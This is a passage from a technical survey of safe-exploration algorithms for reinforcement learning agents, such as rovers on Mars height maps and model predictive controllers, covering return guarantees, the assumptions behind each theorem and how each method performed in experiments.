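The matrix $G$ describes the directions in which the disturbance can push the system, and $\omega(x)$ is the required decrease, which is positive. Like $u_n$, the left side is a prediction plus a slope times the largest possible error. The condition applies only beyond some distance from the target, because a system under continual disturbance cannot come to rest exactly at the target and instead ends up within a fixed distance of it.

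In principle, the error bound from a Gaussian process could serve as $\epsilon(x)$, which would combine learned dynamics with a verifier that needs no fixed grid. Wei and colleagues take $\epsilon(x)$ as given, so the designers would still have to justify the bound, including the difficult choice of $\beta$. The agent would also need a new proof after every policy update, which would take hours on the eight-variable arm. This delay would not reduce safety because, as Berkenkamp and colleagues point out, a certified policy can run for as long as necessary while the computer works on the next one.

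### Getting to the states worth measuring

Faster verification does not help the agent reach the states it has to measure. The 2017 algorithm selects the most uncertain safe state-action pair anywhere in the certified region, and its exploration theorem assumes that the agent can measure there. The backup policy brings the system back towards the target from any state in the region, but it does not provide a route from the target to the chosen state. An experimenter can start a simulated pendulum at the right angle and speed, but somebody may have to set up a real machine by hand. Wendl and colleagues describe the method as relying on manual resets at every time step.

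In 2016, Berkenkamp and colleagues assumed a controller that can drive the system to the chosen state without leaving the region, and suggested restricting the choice to states that the agent can reach safely. In 2017, they acknowledged that unreachable states limit any safe exploration scheme in practice. The assumption about the controller affects only the claim of full exploration. An agent that measures whatever safe pairs it happens to reach is still safe, but it may never collect the data it needs to enlarge the region. Later methods use the learned model to plan how the agent can reach new states under its own control and still get back.

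## Guaranteeing a way back in a finite environment

A rover mapping new ground needs a policy that would bring it home from wherever it is. A region of attraction is of little use here because the rover never settles at a target. When the environment has a finite number of states, such as the squares of a grid, a computer can look for a return policy by working through the possible moves.

### Getting home when recalled

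Moldovan and Abbeel consider a rover that does not know exactly what its moves will do. It holds a belief $b$, a probability distribution over the possible transition rules $P$, and updates the belief with each observation. The rover follows an outbound policy $\pi_o$ until an operator recalls it at time $T$, in some state $s_T$. It then switches to a return policy $\pi_r$ and heads for its home state $s_0$. The outbound policy is $\delta$-safe if

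$$\exists\,\pi_r:\quad \mathbb{E}_{P\sim b}\;\mathbb{E}_{s_T\sim\pi_o}\Big[\Pr\big[\text{the rover reaches } s_0 \text{ from } s_T \text{ under } \pi_r\big]\Big]\ge\delta.$$

Here $\delta$ is the lowest acceptable probability of success. (In the confidence bounds of earlier sections it was the highest acceptable probability of failure.) The recall comes with probability $1-\gamma$ at each step. In the Mars experiment $\gamma$ was 0.999, so a recall came after about 1,000 steps on average.

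The definition allows any damage that leaves the agent able to return. A rover fails if it tips over and can no longer get home, but not if it dents a wheel and still drives back. Designers who also want to limit damage can add a second constraint, such as a limit on the probability of leaving a chosen set of states.

### Three simpler definitions that fail

An action's safety may depend on how often the rover takes it, so labelling each action as safe or unsafe, though easier, may not work. Suppose a patch of sand traps the rover on 2% of crossings. A policy that crosses it once leaves a 98% chance of getting home, while a policy that crosses it a hundred times leaves 13%. With $\delta=0.9$, only the first policy is safe, although both use the same action in the same place.

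The definition of $\delta$-safety requires a single return policy that works on enough of the maps the rover considers possible. Requiring only that each map contain some way home would be too weak. Suppose there are two equally likely maps. On one, the upper path leads home and the lower path ends in a pit, and on the other the paths are swapped. Both maps contain a way home, but the rover has to guess which path to take.

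The last mistake is to average the possible maps and plan on the average. Suppose the only way home is up a ramp that the rover has not yet seen clearly. There is an 80% chance that the ramp is gentle enough for every attempt to succeed, and a 20% chance that every attempt will fail. In the averaged model, each attempt succeeds independently with probability 0.8, so a rover that keeps trying is certain to get home eventually, when its real chance is 0.8 however often it tries.

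### Planning the return first

Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether a $\delta$-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it quickly for every large problem. Their proof turns a logical formula into a maze. To get home, the rover must pass through one square for each clause of the formula, and each square is open only if a particular statement is true. The rover has no information about which statements are true, so it must pick a route whose squares could all be open at once. Such a route exists exactly when some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula, and deciding whether there is such an assignment is a standard NP-hard problem.

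They get round this by returning to the averaged model $\bar P$ and adding a penalty for ignorance:

$$\sigma(s,a)=\sum_{s'}\mathbb{E}_{P\sim b}\Big[\min\big(0,\;P(s'\mid s,a)-\bar P(s'\mid s,a)\big)\Big]$$

The penalty is zero when an action's effect is known, and becomes more negative as the possible rules differ more about that effect. With this penalty, the averaged model gives a lower bound on the true probability of return.

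For the ramp, the penalty is $-0.16$ for the outcome "climbs" and $-0.16$ for "stays put", or $-0.32$ per attempt. The bound $v$ on the chance of getting home then satisfies

$$v=0.8-0.32+0.2\,v,\qquad\text{so}\quad v=0.6.$$

This is below the true 0.8, whereas the plain average gave 1, but it puts the chance of failure at 40% instead of 20%. Moldovan and Abbeel report the same twofold overestimate for a case in their grid-world experiment where one of five possible heights for an unseen square would block the return.

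Planning now splits into two problems that a computer can solve efficiently:

1. Find the return policy that maximises the bound. This is an ordinary MDP in which reaching home earns 1 and each step on the way incurs its penalty. The result is a value $v(s)$ for every state.
2. Find the outbound policy that earns the most reward and exploration bonus in the averaged model, subject to

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_o}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big((1-\gamma)\,v(s_t)+\gamma\,\sigma(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big]\ge\delta.$$

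The factor $\gamma^t(1-\gamma)$ is the probability that the recall comes at step $t$. Every policy that meets this constraint is $\delta$-safe, but some $\delta$-safe policies do not meet it, so the rover may skip trips that are $\delta$-safe. The solution is usually a stochastic policy, and sampling actions from it sometimes made the rover wander aimlessly. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore have the rover take the proposed action with the best safety score.

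The rover repeats both steps after every move, and in the published algorithm each new plan treats the current state as home. The guarantee therefore covers one plan at a time. If 35 successive plans each carried the full 2% risk allowed, and the risks were independent, the rover would have only about an even chance of retracing the whole chain.

### Safer rovers that explored more

In the grid-world tests, each square had a height from 1 to 5. The rover could drop any distance but climb only one level at a time. When it reached a square, it saw the heights of the neighbouring squares. On randomly generated grids of up to 40 by 40 squares, rovers with the safety constraint explored more of the map than rovers without it, which followed their exploration bonus into holes and got stuck.

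The Mars simulation used a real height map of a 2 km by 1 km area, divided into squares 20 metres wide. The rover had the same slope limits as the one at the crater's rim, and it ran for 15,000 steps. The table shows how much the rover reduced the entropy of the height map, a measure of the remaining uncertainty, and the average planning time per step.

| Required probability of return | Reduction in entropy | Planning time per step |
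|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 seconds |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 seconds |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 seconds |
| None | 3,214 | 1.6 seconds |

Even the most cautious of these rovers learned more than twice as much as the unconstrained one, which soon got stuck in a crater. A rover that applied the 0.98 limit to the plain average, without the penalty, did as badly as the unconstrained one. The results cover only one area. Moldovan and Abbeel also do not report how often rovers lost their way home at each level, so the experiment does not test whether the return rate matched $\delta$. Planning is slow, at 5.9 seconds a step, so a run of 15,000 steps takes about a day.

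### SafeMDP: safe, reachable and returnable

Turchetta and colleagues simplified the problem by assuming that the agent knows exactly where every action leads and that only the safety feature $z$ is unknown. This is plausible for a rover on a grid, which knows that "east" leads to the square on its right but has to learn whether the ground makes the move dangerous. Because the moves are known, the agent can check for a way back just by searching through them, without a belief over transition rules.

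Their algorithm, SafeMDP, keeps two sets. The first, $S_t$, contains the states that the confidence bounds and the Lipschitz constant certify as passing the threshold. The second, $\hat S_t$, contains the states the agent may actually visit:

$$\hat S_t=\{s\in S_t\mid s\in R^{\text{reach}}(\hat S_{t-1})\;\text{ and }\; s\in\bar R^{\text{ret}}(S_t,\hat S_{t-1})\}$$

The set $R^{\text{reach}}(\hat S_{t-1})$ holds the previous safe set and every state one move away from it. Repeating the one-step return operator until nothing changes gives the set $\bar R^{\text{ret}}(S_t,\hat S_{t-1})$, which holds every state with a path back to the previous safe set through states in $S_t$. The path can be any length and can run through states the agent has never visited, as long as the bounds certify them.

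Each round of the algorithm goes as follows:

1. Update $S_t$ and $\hat S_t$ from the latest bounds.
2. List the expanders, which are the states in $\hat S_t$ where a good enough reading would certify at least one new state.
3. Choose the expander with the widest confidence interval.
4. Drive there by the shortest path through certified states and take a reading.
5. Stop when no expander is left, or when the widest interval among them is no more than a tolerance $\varepsilon$.

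If safety depends on the direction of travel, as it does on a slope, the designers add a state with its own safety value for each move. For example, the rover passes through the state "driving from 3 to 4" on its way from square 3 to square 4.

### Five cells

Suppose a rover can climb at most 0.5 metres between neighbouring cells but can drop any distance. On the map, cells 1, 2 and 3 lie in a row, with cell 5 below cell 2 and cell 4 below cell 3. Cells 1 and 2 have a height of 0 metres, cell 3 is at 0.3 metres, cell 4 at $-0.4$ and cell 5 at $-0.1$. The rover does not know these heights in advance.

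| Move | Change in height | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 4 | 0.7 metres down | Yes |
| 4 to 3 | 0.7 metres up | No |
| 4 to 5 | 0.3 metres up | Yes |
| 5 to 2 | 0.1 metres up | Yes |

The rover starts with the safe set $\{1,2,3\}$. Its readings certify the drop from 3 to 4, but the confidence interval at cell 5 is still too wide to certify the climbs from 4 to 5 and from 5 to 2. The return operator finds no certified moves from other cells into $\{1,2,3\}$, so cell 4 stays off limits, although driving into it would break no threshold.

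The rover then takes a reading at cell 2, next to cell 5, which narrows the interval enough to certify both climbs. The first application of the return operator adds cell 5, which leads directly to cell 2, and the second adds cell 4, which leads to cell 5. Both cells are one move from the old safe set, so both join it. The rover may now drop from cell 3 to cell 4, although its way back depends on cell 5, which it has never visited. It could get stuck if the bounds at cell 5 are wrong.

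### What the theorem promises

The main theorem applies if the safety feature's norm is within the known bound, its Lipschitz constant is correct, the noise is bounded, the seed is safe and connected, and the agent uses the theoretical multiplier $\beta_t$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, where $\delta$ is again a failure probability, every state the agent visits then passes the threshold, and exploration is complete to within $\varepsilon$. This means that after a finite number of readings, the safe set contains every state that an agent could safely certify if it knew the safety feature to within $\varepsilon$. The set only ever contains states that an agent with exact readings could certify.

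Unlike the guarantee for $\delta$-safe policies, this one covers the whole run at once. But the number of readings it allows for is enormous. The theorem gives it as the smallest $t$ with

$$\frac{t}{\beta_t\,\gamma_t}\ge\frac{8}{\log(1+\eta^{-2})}\cdot\frac{|\bar R_0|}{\varepsilon^2},$$

where $|\bar R_0|$ is the number of states that are safely reachable with exact readings, $\eta$ is the noise level and $\gamma_t$ is the information gain. Take 1,000 states, $\eta=0.1$, $\varepsilon=0.2$, a norm bound of 1 and a failure probability of 5%. Even if $\gamma_t$ never rose above 1, the formula would give more than 300 billion readings. A real agent needs far fewer, because one reading is informative about many states, but the theorem doesn't show how many fewer.

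### The crater test

Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on a height map of a Martian area 120 metres by 70, divided into squares one metre wide. The rover started on level ground. One corner of the map had a hill too steep to climb, and another had a crater that the rover could enter but not leave. They took the rover's climbing limit to be 30 degrees and set the threshold at 25. Moldovan and Abbeel had assumed 5 degrees for the same rover, though both papers cite the same engineering guide. Each version ran for 525 iterations or until it first attempted an unsafe move.

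| Version | What happened |
|---|---|
| Full algorithm | Explored over 80% of the safely reachable area without an unsafe move |
| No return check | Soon reached a place with no safe path to its next target |
| No safety check | Crossed the rim of the crater and attempted an unsafe move |
| No search for expanders | Stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area |
| Random moves | Attempted an unsafe move after some exploration |

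The version without a safety check still checked whether the rover could return, but this check was useless by itself. The known moves don't account for slopes, so they let the rover get from any square to any other. Only slopes make some moves impossible, and this version ignored them.

The run shows that each part of the algorithm is necessary. It doesn't confirm the theorem, since the rover used the narrower intervals with $\beta=2$ and settings that Turchetta and colleagues had tuned on a known map. The run also covered only one area from one starting point.

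### Exploring only towards a goal

SafeMDP maps the whole safe region, including parts irrelevant to the task. A rover heading for a rock to the north would still spend time certifying squares to the south. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) introduced GoOSE, an algorithm that certifies only what is needed to reach a given goal.

GoOSE keeps an optimistic safe set alongside the certified one. It computes the optimistic set from the upper confidence bound instead of the lower one, so the set contains every state that might still turn out to be safe, reachable and returnable. A separate planner, which need not account for safety, proposes a target from this set. If the target is already certified, the agent goes there. Otherwise, GoOSE ranks the uncertified states by how easily a path through them could reach the target. It finds the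 highest-ranked states whose safety could be determined by a measurement inside the certified set, then takes the most uncertain of those measurements. This continues until the target is certified or drops out of the optimistic set, in which case the planner proposes another.

GoOSE also expands the certified set faster. In each round, SafeMDP adds only states one move from the previous set, so a corridor of 50 squares can take 49 rounds to certify even if a single reading is enough to show that all of it is safe. GoOSE repeats the expansion within a round until the set stops changing.

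The safety theorem holds for any way of ranking states, so a poor ranking makes exploration slower but not less safe. In the worst case, GoOSE explores everything, as SafeMDP does. GoOSE's theorem uses a tighter multiplier, and with the same inputs as before it gives about 155,000 readings instead of 300 billion.

On 64 simulated Mars trips across 16 sites, GoOSE needed 30% as many readings as SafeMDP to find a first safe path to its goal, and 38% as much computing time per iteration. A reward-seeking algorithm that Wachi, Sui, Yue and Ono published in 2018 needed 38% as many readings as SafeMDP and travelled far less than GoOSE while exploring. However, it took about five times as long per iteration as SafeMDP and is not guaranteed to find a path when one exists. Before each trip, Turchetta and colleagues fitted the Gaussian process to 1,000 noisy measurements from random points on the map,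 which they suggest could come from satellite images. They again used a fixed multiplier, this time 3.

### Certifying first and earning reward later

An agent that has a reward to maximise rather than a single goal to reach must also choose how much of the environment to certify. SNO-MDP, the algorithm in *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Wachi and Sui, 2020), works in two phases. It first expands the certified set much as SafeMDP does. It then stays inside that set and maximises reward, treating each state's reward as if it were at the upper end of its confidence interval so that the agent tries states that might be good. This optimism cannot lead the agent into a trap, as it did the rover with the R-MAX bonus, because the first phase has already excluded traps.

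Completing the first phase can waste time, so Wachi and Sui added a test for stopping early. The agent plans as if it could enter every state in the optimistic safe set. It assumes the highest plausible reward for states outside the certified set and the lowest plausible reward for states inside. If the best policy under these assumptions never leaves the certified set, more exploration could not increase the agent's reward. For example, a rover guaranteed at least 0.9 per step on the plateau does not need to certify a ridge where it could earn at most 0.8.

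Stopping early provably keeps the final policy near-optimal. A variant that weights each uncertified state by its probability of passing the threshold stops sooner but lacks this guarantee. Neither stopping test affects safety, because the agent stays in the certified set either way.

Wachi and Sui compared the methods on a Mars map of 40 by 30 squares, where slopes above 25 degrees were unsafe. Rewards are reported as fractions of what an agent would earn if it knew the map from the start.

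| Method | Reward |
|---|---|
| SNO-MDP, stopping early by the practical test | 0.81 |
| SNO-MDP, stopping early by the proved test | 0.78 |
| The 2018 algorithm | 0.59 |
| SNO-MDP, full first phase | 0.49 |
| SafeMDP | 0.34 |

No method took an unsafe action. Without early stopping, SNO-MDP collected less reward than the older algorithm it was meant to improve on, because it spent so long certifying states as safe.

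SafeMDP's theorem bounds exploration time in readings, while Wachi and Sui bound it in moves, so they multiply by the diameter $D$ of the environment to allow for travel between readings. They define $D$ over the whole environment, so a crater with no exit anywhere on the map makes $D$ infinite. The bound on exploration time is then infinite too, which makes it useless for the maps where return matters most. The safety part of the theorem doesn't depend on $D$.

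### CoLSafe-MDP

Murali and colleagues fixed this in 2026 with an algorithm called CoLSafe-MDP. It keeps the two phases of SNO-MDP but defines $D$ as the greatest shortest-path distance between any two states in the certified set. This distance is always finite because the return check keeps the set connected. If $N$ nearby readings are enough to bring the error at a state below a chosen level $\bar\beta$, the first phase ends within $D\,|S|\,N$ moves. On a 20-by-20 grid with $D=38$ and $N=10$, this bound is about 150,000 moves. It assumes the worst case, in which a reading at one square does not reduce the error at neighbouring squares.

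They also replaced the Gaussian process with the Nadaraya-Watson estimator, which makes the algorithm fast. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the agent never enters a state below the threshold, and its final policy falls short of the best safe one by at most $2\bar\beta/(1-\gamma)$ in total discounted reward, or an average of $2\bar\beta$ per step. At the paper's settings, $\bar\beta$ must exceed 0.08, so the bound on the shortfall stays above 0.16 per step however much data the agent collects.

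The Mars comparison used a 40-by-40 grid on which slopes above 29 degrees were unsafe. The baseline was SNO-MDP with early stopping.

| | CoLSafe-MDP | SNO-MDP |
|---|---|---|
| Certified safe states | 1,979 | 674 |
| Violations | 0 | 1 |
| Computing time, first phase | 0.79 seconds | 10.73 seconds |
| Computing time, second phase | 35.04 seconds | 75.85 seconds |
| Mean reward of the final policy | 0.981 | 0.567 |

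The difference in computing time is large, and the same pattern appeared on synthetic grids. The count of certified states, 1,979, is nearly three times the baseline's but harder to interpret. A 40-by-40 grid has only 1,600 squares, about a sixth of them unsafe here, so the figure cannot be a count of distinct safe squares, and the paper does not explain it. SNO-MDP is also designed to stop early and leave squares uncertified when certifying more would not increase the reward, although its low reward suggests that it stopped too soon here.

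The lack of violations is also an empirical result. Murali and colleagues reused the Lipschitz constant of 0.08 from their synthetic grid, and the theorem covers the Mars run only if the real slopes change no faster than that.

### Maps without one-way moves

The experiments with GoOSE, SNO-MDP and CoLSafe-MDP provide weaker evidence about return than their theorems do. Turchetta and colleagues' 2019 tests of GoOSE used the absolute steepness between two squares, so a move was equally safe in both directions. The other two papers assigned safety to squares instead of moves, and the rover could always step between neighbouring squares in either direction. On all these maps, a rover that had entered a safe square could leave the way it came. A return check would have had nothing to exclude, so an algorithm without one would have been just as safe.

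The theorems cover maps with one-way moves, but the evidence that the check works in practice comes from the earlier experiments, where rovers could drop into places they could not climb out of.

### When moves can go wrong

All the algorithms from SafeMDP onwards assume that an action taken in a given state always leads to the same next state. But a rover on loose sand may slide sideways, so a return path that depends on ten exact moves is a weak guarantee. Even a safe target can be dangerous to aim for if there is a pit beside it.

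Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Stochastic Explorer*, extended GoOSE to random transitions with known probabilities. Let $T(x,a)$ be the random state that follows action $a$ in state $x$, let $\hat S$ be the current safe set, and let $I$ be the states that pass the threshold. Their one-step return operator is

$$r(\hat S,I)=\hat S\cup\{x\in I\mid\exists a:\ \Pr[T(x,a)\in\hat S]>0\ \text{ and }\ \Pr[T(x,a)\in I]=1\}.$$

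The action must have some chance of getting the agent back and no chance of taking it below the threshold. As before, repeating the operator adds states that are further away.

One round of this can keep states from which the agent may get stuck. Suppose the move home from cell 6 works half the time and otherwise slides the rover into cell 7, which meets the threshold but has no way out. The operator drops cell 7 but keeps cell 6, since the rover can get home from there and neither outcome violates the threshold. Shinde and colleagues then run the calculation again with $I$ replaced by the states that survived. A slide from cell 6 would now leave the permitted set, so the operator drops cell 6 too. They repeat this until the set stops changing. From every state in the final set $R$, the agent will get back with probability 1 if it keeps trying.

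A further condition, safe arrival, applies to the way out. The agent may aim for a new state $x$ only if some action from a state $y$ in the safe set could reach it and every possible landing place is returnable:

$$\exists\,y\in\hat S,\,a:\quad \Pr[T(y,a)=x]>0\ \text{ and }\ \Pr[T(y,a)\in R]=1$$

With deterministic moves, the only landing place is $x$ itself, and the condition reduces to the old requirement that the agent can reach $x$.

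In 80 simulated trials on eight maps, the rover moved as intended only 35% of the time and otherwise slid to one of two diagonal squares. Shinde and colleagues' method reached the goal in every trial without a safety violation. A version of GoOSE that checked its intended next square before each move reached the goal in 35% of trials and entered an unsafe state in the rest. The new method took longer to finish, exploring about 1,750 states on average compared with 560 for the GoOSE version, partly because the GoOSE runs often ended early in an accident.

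"Keep trying until it works" is valid reasoning here because the probabilities are known and each attempt is independent. The same reasoning failed on Moldovan and Abbeel's ramp. It would also fail here if the designers assumed a 50% chance of success because they didn't know whether the sand would hold, and in fact it never did. The rover would fail on every attempt, but the calculation would still classify the state as returnable.

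### What the agent has to know about its moves

The table sets out the assumptions about transitions and whether each method's tests contained moves that the agent could not simply reverse.

| Method | Transitions | Guarantee of return, if the assumptions hold | Irreversible moves in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\delta$-safe policies | Random and unknown, with a belief over the possible rules | Probability at least $\delta$, renewed with each plan | Yes |
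| SafeMDP | Deterministic and known | Joint over the run | Yes |
| GoOSE, SNO-MDP, CoLSafe-MDP | Deterministic and known | Joint over the run | No |
| Safe Stochastic Explorer, on a grid | Random, with known probabilities | Eventual return with probability 1 while the safety bounds hold | Yes, through random slides |

Only Moldovan and Abbeel's agent learns what its actions do, and their paper doesn't prove that the agent will eventually explore everything it safely could. Turchetta and colleagues mention a 2019 method by Bıyık and others that explores with unknown transitions while keeping a way back, but it requires deterministic transitions and noise-free observations.

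A finite grid is a strong assumption, because the number of states multiplies with every extra variable, as it did in the Lyapunov grid test. Shinde and colleagues also built a version for continuous states, but it guarantees only that the agent stays above the safety threshold with high probability, not that it can return. In 425 simulated runs, this version violated the threshold 7% of the time, compared with 50% for the GoOSE baseline. Some of the continuous version's runs ended with the rover stuck short of the goal.

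## Planning a return path in a continuous system

On a grid, a computer can list every state from which the rover can get home. A car or a drone has positions and speeds that vary continuously, so no such list exists. Instead, the agent can work out a complete plan that ends somewhere safe before each move, and make the move only if it has such a plan.

### Plan, act, plan again

Model predictive control is a standard technique in control engineering. At each step, the controller uses a model to plan its actions over the next $T$ steps, where $T$ is called the horizon. It carries out only the first action, observes the new state and plans again from there.

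Planning over a finite horizon does not by itself keep a system safe. A car that plans two seconds ahead may drive at full speed towards a wall three seconds away and be unable to stop once the wall comes within its horizon. To prevent this, designers supply a terminal safe set $\mathcal X_{\text{safe}}$ and a backup policy that keeps the system in that set forever once it is there. Every plan must respect all the limits along the way and end in $\mathcal X_{\text{safe}}$, under every model of the dynamics consistent with the data. If the agent cannot find a new plan that qualifies, it carries out the rest of the last valid one.

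As an example, a cart drives towards a wall at 10 m/s and replans every second. Its terminal safe set consists of the states in which it is standing still short of the wall, and its backup policy is to keep the brakes on. From the data so far, we know only that full braking slows the cart at between 4 and 6 m/s², so in the worst case it needs $10^2/(2\times4)=12.5$ metres to stop. To keep the arithmetic simple, every plan is to hold the current speed for one second and then brake to a halt.

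| Distance to the wall | Distance the plan needs at worst | What the cart does |
|---|---|---|
| 41 m | 22.5 m | Holds its speed |
| 31 m | 22.5 m | Holds its speed |
| 21 m | 22.5 m | Finds no valid plan, so it brakes as the previous plan prescribed |

The cart stops between 8.5 and 12.7 metres from the wall. It was still safe when it found no plan at 21 metres, because the plan made at 31 metres already had it braking from that point. If the cart learns from this braking that its braking rate is between 4.9 and 5.1 m/s², a plan needs only 20.2 metres, so next time it can hold its speed at 21 metres too.

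The general proof is by induction. At the start the system is in $\mathcal X_{\text{safe}}$, where following the backup policy is a valid plan. Now suppose the agent has a valid plan at step $t$ and carries out the first action. If it finds a new valid plan at step $t+1$, it uses that plan. Otherwise it keeps the remaining $T-1$ steps of the old plan and adds one step of the backup policy. The old plan ended in $\mathcal X_{\text{safe}}$ and the backup policy keeps the system there, so the extended plan is valid. The agent therefore always has a valid plan.

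The safety argument depends on a single event, which is that the true dynamics lie within the error bounds everywhere. If this event has probability at least $1-\delta$, the system stays safe over the entire run with at least that probability, so the risk does not build up from step to step.

### Carrying the error forward

*Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2018) turns this scheme into an algorithm called SafeMPC. Like the 2017 Lyapunov method, it treats the dynamics as a known model $h$ plus an unknown error $g$, which it learns with a Gaussian process. The designers must know a bound on the norm of $g$, and Lipschitz constants for $g$ and for the slope of $h$. They must also supply the terminal safe set and the backup policy.

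Predicting several steps ahead is harder than predicting one. After the first action, the agent knows its next state only to within an error bound, so it has to predict the second step from a whole region of possible states. SafeMPC encloses that region in an ellipsoid $R_t$ and computes a new ellipsoid $R_{t+1}$ that contains every state the system could reach from it. With a single state variable the ellipsoid is an interval, and its half-width $r_t$ grows as follows:

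$$r_{t+1}=|a|\,r_t+\beta\sigma+\tfrac12L_{\nabla h}\,r_t^2+L_g\,r_t$$

Here $a$ is the slope of the known model at the centre of the interval, and $\beta\sigma$ is the Gaussian process's error bound there. The last two terms allow for the curvature of the known model and for changes in the unknown error away from the centre. With $a=1.1$, $\beta\sigma=0.05$ and both Lipschitz constants at 0.2, the half-widths after steps one to five are 0.05, 0.12, 0.20, 0.32 and 0.47, so the prediction is about nine times as uncertain after five steps as after one.

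Part of this growth comes from planning a fixed list of actions, which doesn't let the agent correct its course as it observes new states. SafeMPC instead plans a feedback rule for each step, which pushes the system back towards the centre of the ellipsoid. If the action adds directly to the next state and the feedback reduces the multiplier $a$ from 1.1 to 0.5, the half-width after five steps is about 0.15.

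The computer then looks for the plan with the lowest cost that satisfies

$$R_t\subset\mathcal X,\qquad \pi_t(R_t)\subset\mathcal U\qquad\text{and}\qquad R_T\subset\mathcal X_{\text{safe}},$$

where $\mathcal X$ and $\mathcal U$ are the permitted states and actions. The main theorem states that a system that starts in $\mathcal X_{\text{safe}}$ stays within its limits at all times with probability at least $1-\delta$. It does not promise that the agent will explore everything it safely could.

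A safe return is often much shorter than the task. A car may need only a moment to return to the middle of its lane, but it must plan for a corner well in advance. SafeMPC can therefore plan a second, longer trajectory for performance, using a prediction method that takes less computation but has no guarantee. The two plans must share their first action, so the agent's next action always begins a safe return.

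Koller and colleagues tested horizons of one to five steps on a simulated inverted pendulum and measured how much the agent learned about the dynamics. With a one-step horizon, the pendulum could move only one step outside the terminal safe set, and learning soon levelled off. A four-step horizon worked best. With five steps, the uncertainty at the end of the plan was at first too large for effective exploration, but it shrank as the agent collected data, so Koller and colleagues suggest lengthening the horizon during the run. Results were similar in 200-step runs without resets, where the extra performance trajectory improved exploration at every horizon except one step.

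The theorem does not cover these runs, because they used the fixed multiplier $\beta=2$. The experiments also derived the terminal safe set from the backup policy's true region of attraction, which would have to be estimated for a real machine. The results show how much information the agent gathered but not how often the pendulum fell.

### Known motion, unknown hazards

Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems*, studied an agent that knows exactly how it moves but not where the hazards are. SafeMDP made the same assumption on a grid. The safety feature $q(x)$ must stay at or above zero, and a Gaussian process gives it a lower bound $l_n$ and an upper bound $u_n$ after $n$ readings. In place of the return operator for finite grids, they define a reachable returnable set:

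$$\mathcal R_T(\mathbb X_n,\mathcal S)=\{x(t')\;:\;x(0)\in\mathbb X_n,\;\;x(T)\in\mathbb X_n,\;\;x(t)\in\mathcal S\ \text{for all } t\in[0,T]\}$$

These are the states the agent can visit on a round trip that lasts time $T$, starts and ends in the terminal safe set $\mathbb X_n$, and stays within $\mathcal S$. Instead of computing the whole set, the algorithm looks for a single round trip through certified states that passes a point where $u_n-l_n$ is at least a tolerance $\varepsilon$. The agent makes the trip, takes a reading at that point and updates its bounds. Exploration stops when no such trip remains.

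For safety, the theory needs a known norm bound and a terminal safe set inside the certified states. The agent must be able to stay in that set and to travel safely between any two of its points. With probability at least $1-p$, it then never enters an unsafe state, and the number of readings $n$ it takes satisfies

$$\frac{n}{\beta_n\gamma_n}\le\frac{8}{\log(1+\sigma^{-2})}\cdot\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2},$$

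where $\sigma$ is the noise level and $\gamma_n$ the information gain. SafeMDP's bound has the same form, but multiplied by the number of reachable states. With the inputs for which GoOSE's theorem gave 155,000 readings on a map of 1,000 states, this one gives about 155. (Both figures hold the information gain at 1, which is optimistic.)

To prove that the agent explores everything it safely can, Prajapat and colleagues also assume that it can approach the edge of the certified region and still get back. Their example of a system that violates this assumption is a pendulum that can rotate in only one direction, with a hazard somewhere on the circle. By the time the pendulum is close enough to detect the hazard, it can no longer avoid a collision, so a safe agent has to keep its distance and never finds out exactly where the hazard is. Many cars, wheeled robots and drones satisfy the assumption.

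The practical algorithm, SageMPC, plans its next path from the point where it took the last measurement, without first returning to the terminal safe set. Each plan must still end in that set. If the agent finds nothing informative within reach, it completes the return and starts again from another point in the set.

The choice of terminal safe set greatly affects how long the plans must be. In tests with a simulated unicycle robot, the set was a single starting state, so every plan had to include the whole way back and needed 80 steps. For a simulated car, the set included every certified place where the car could stand still. The car therefore only had to come to a stop, like the cart, and 25 steps were enough.

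The unicycle explored ten random environments, with four runs in each. It covered the whole safely reachable area without a violation, and finished sooner when it replanned on the way than when it returned after every reading. The car navigated scattered obstacles in one environment and a large obstacle in another. In a third, the goal was unsafe, and the car stopped at the best point it could safely reach. It never hit anything. The conditions were favourable because the experimenters generated the hazards from a Gaussian process, the kind of function the agent's model assumes. The intervals extended only $\sqrt3\approx1.73$ standard deviations on either side, so the theorem does not cover these runs.

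### Exploring with a model that is still wrong

An agent that does not know its own dynamics cannot be sure of reaching the state it wants to measure. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, found a way to make sure that it learns something anyway. Let $\mathcal F_n$ be the set of all dynamics within the current error bounds. The agent chooses a policy that meets two conditions:

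- Under every model in $\mathcal F_n$, the system stays within its limits and ends in the terminal safe set.
- Under at least one model in $\mathcal F_n$, the system passes through a state where the uncertainty is at least $\epsilon_d$.

If the real system follows the optimistic prediction, the agent reaches the uncertain state and measures it. If the system strays far from the prediction, the agent must have passed somewhere it did not know the dynamics well, and it has now collected data there. In both cases it gets at least one reading where the uncertainty was at least $\epsilon_c$, a smaller threshold given by

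$$\epsilon_d=\epsilon_c+L_w\sum_{k=0}^{H-1}(L+L_w)^k\,(\epsilon_c+\bar\eta).$$

$L$ and $L_w$ are the Lipschitz constants of the motion under the policy and of the uncertainty, $\bar\eta$ is the largest possible disturbance, and $H$ is the horizon. With $L=1.2$, $L_w=0.3$ and no noise, $\epsilon_d$ is 35 times $\epsilon_c$ for a horizon of 10 steps and about 2,000 times for 20 steps. The bound on the number of plans grows with $1/\epsilon_c^2$, so going from 10 to 20 steps with the same $\epsilon_d$ multiplies the bound by more than 3,000. Policies that stabilise the system, with $L$ below 1, can avoid this exponential growth.

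The first theorem assumes known norm bounds and Lipschitz constants, bounded noise, and a terminal safe set in which the backup policy can keep the system under every plausible model. The agent must also be able to steer between any two states in that set. Under these assumptions, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the system stays safe at all times and exploration ends after finitely many plans, without resets. By then the agent has certified, up to a tolerance, every safe policy connected to those it started with. Noise sets a lower limit on the tolerance.

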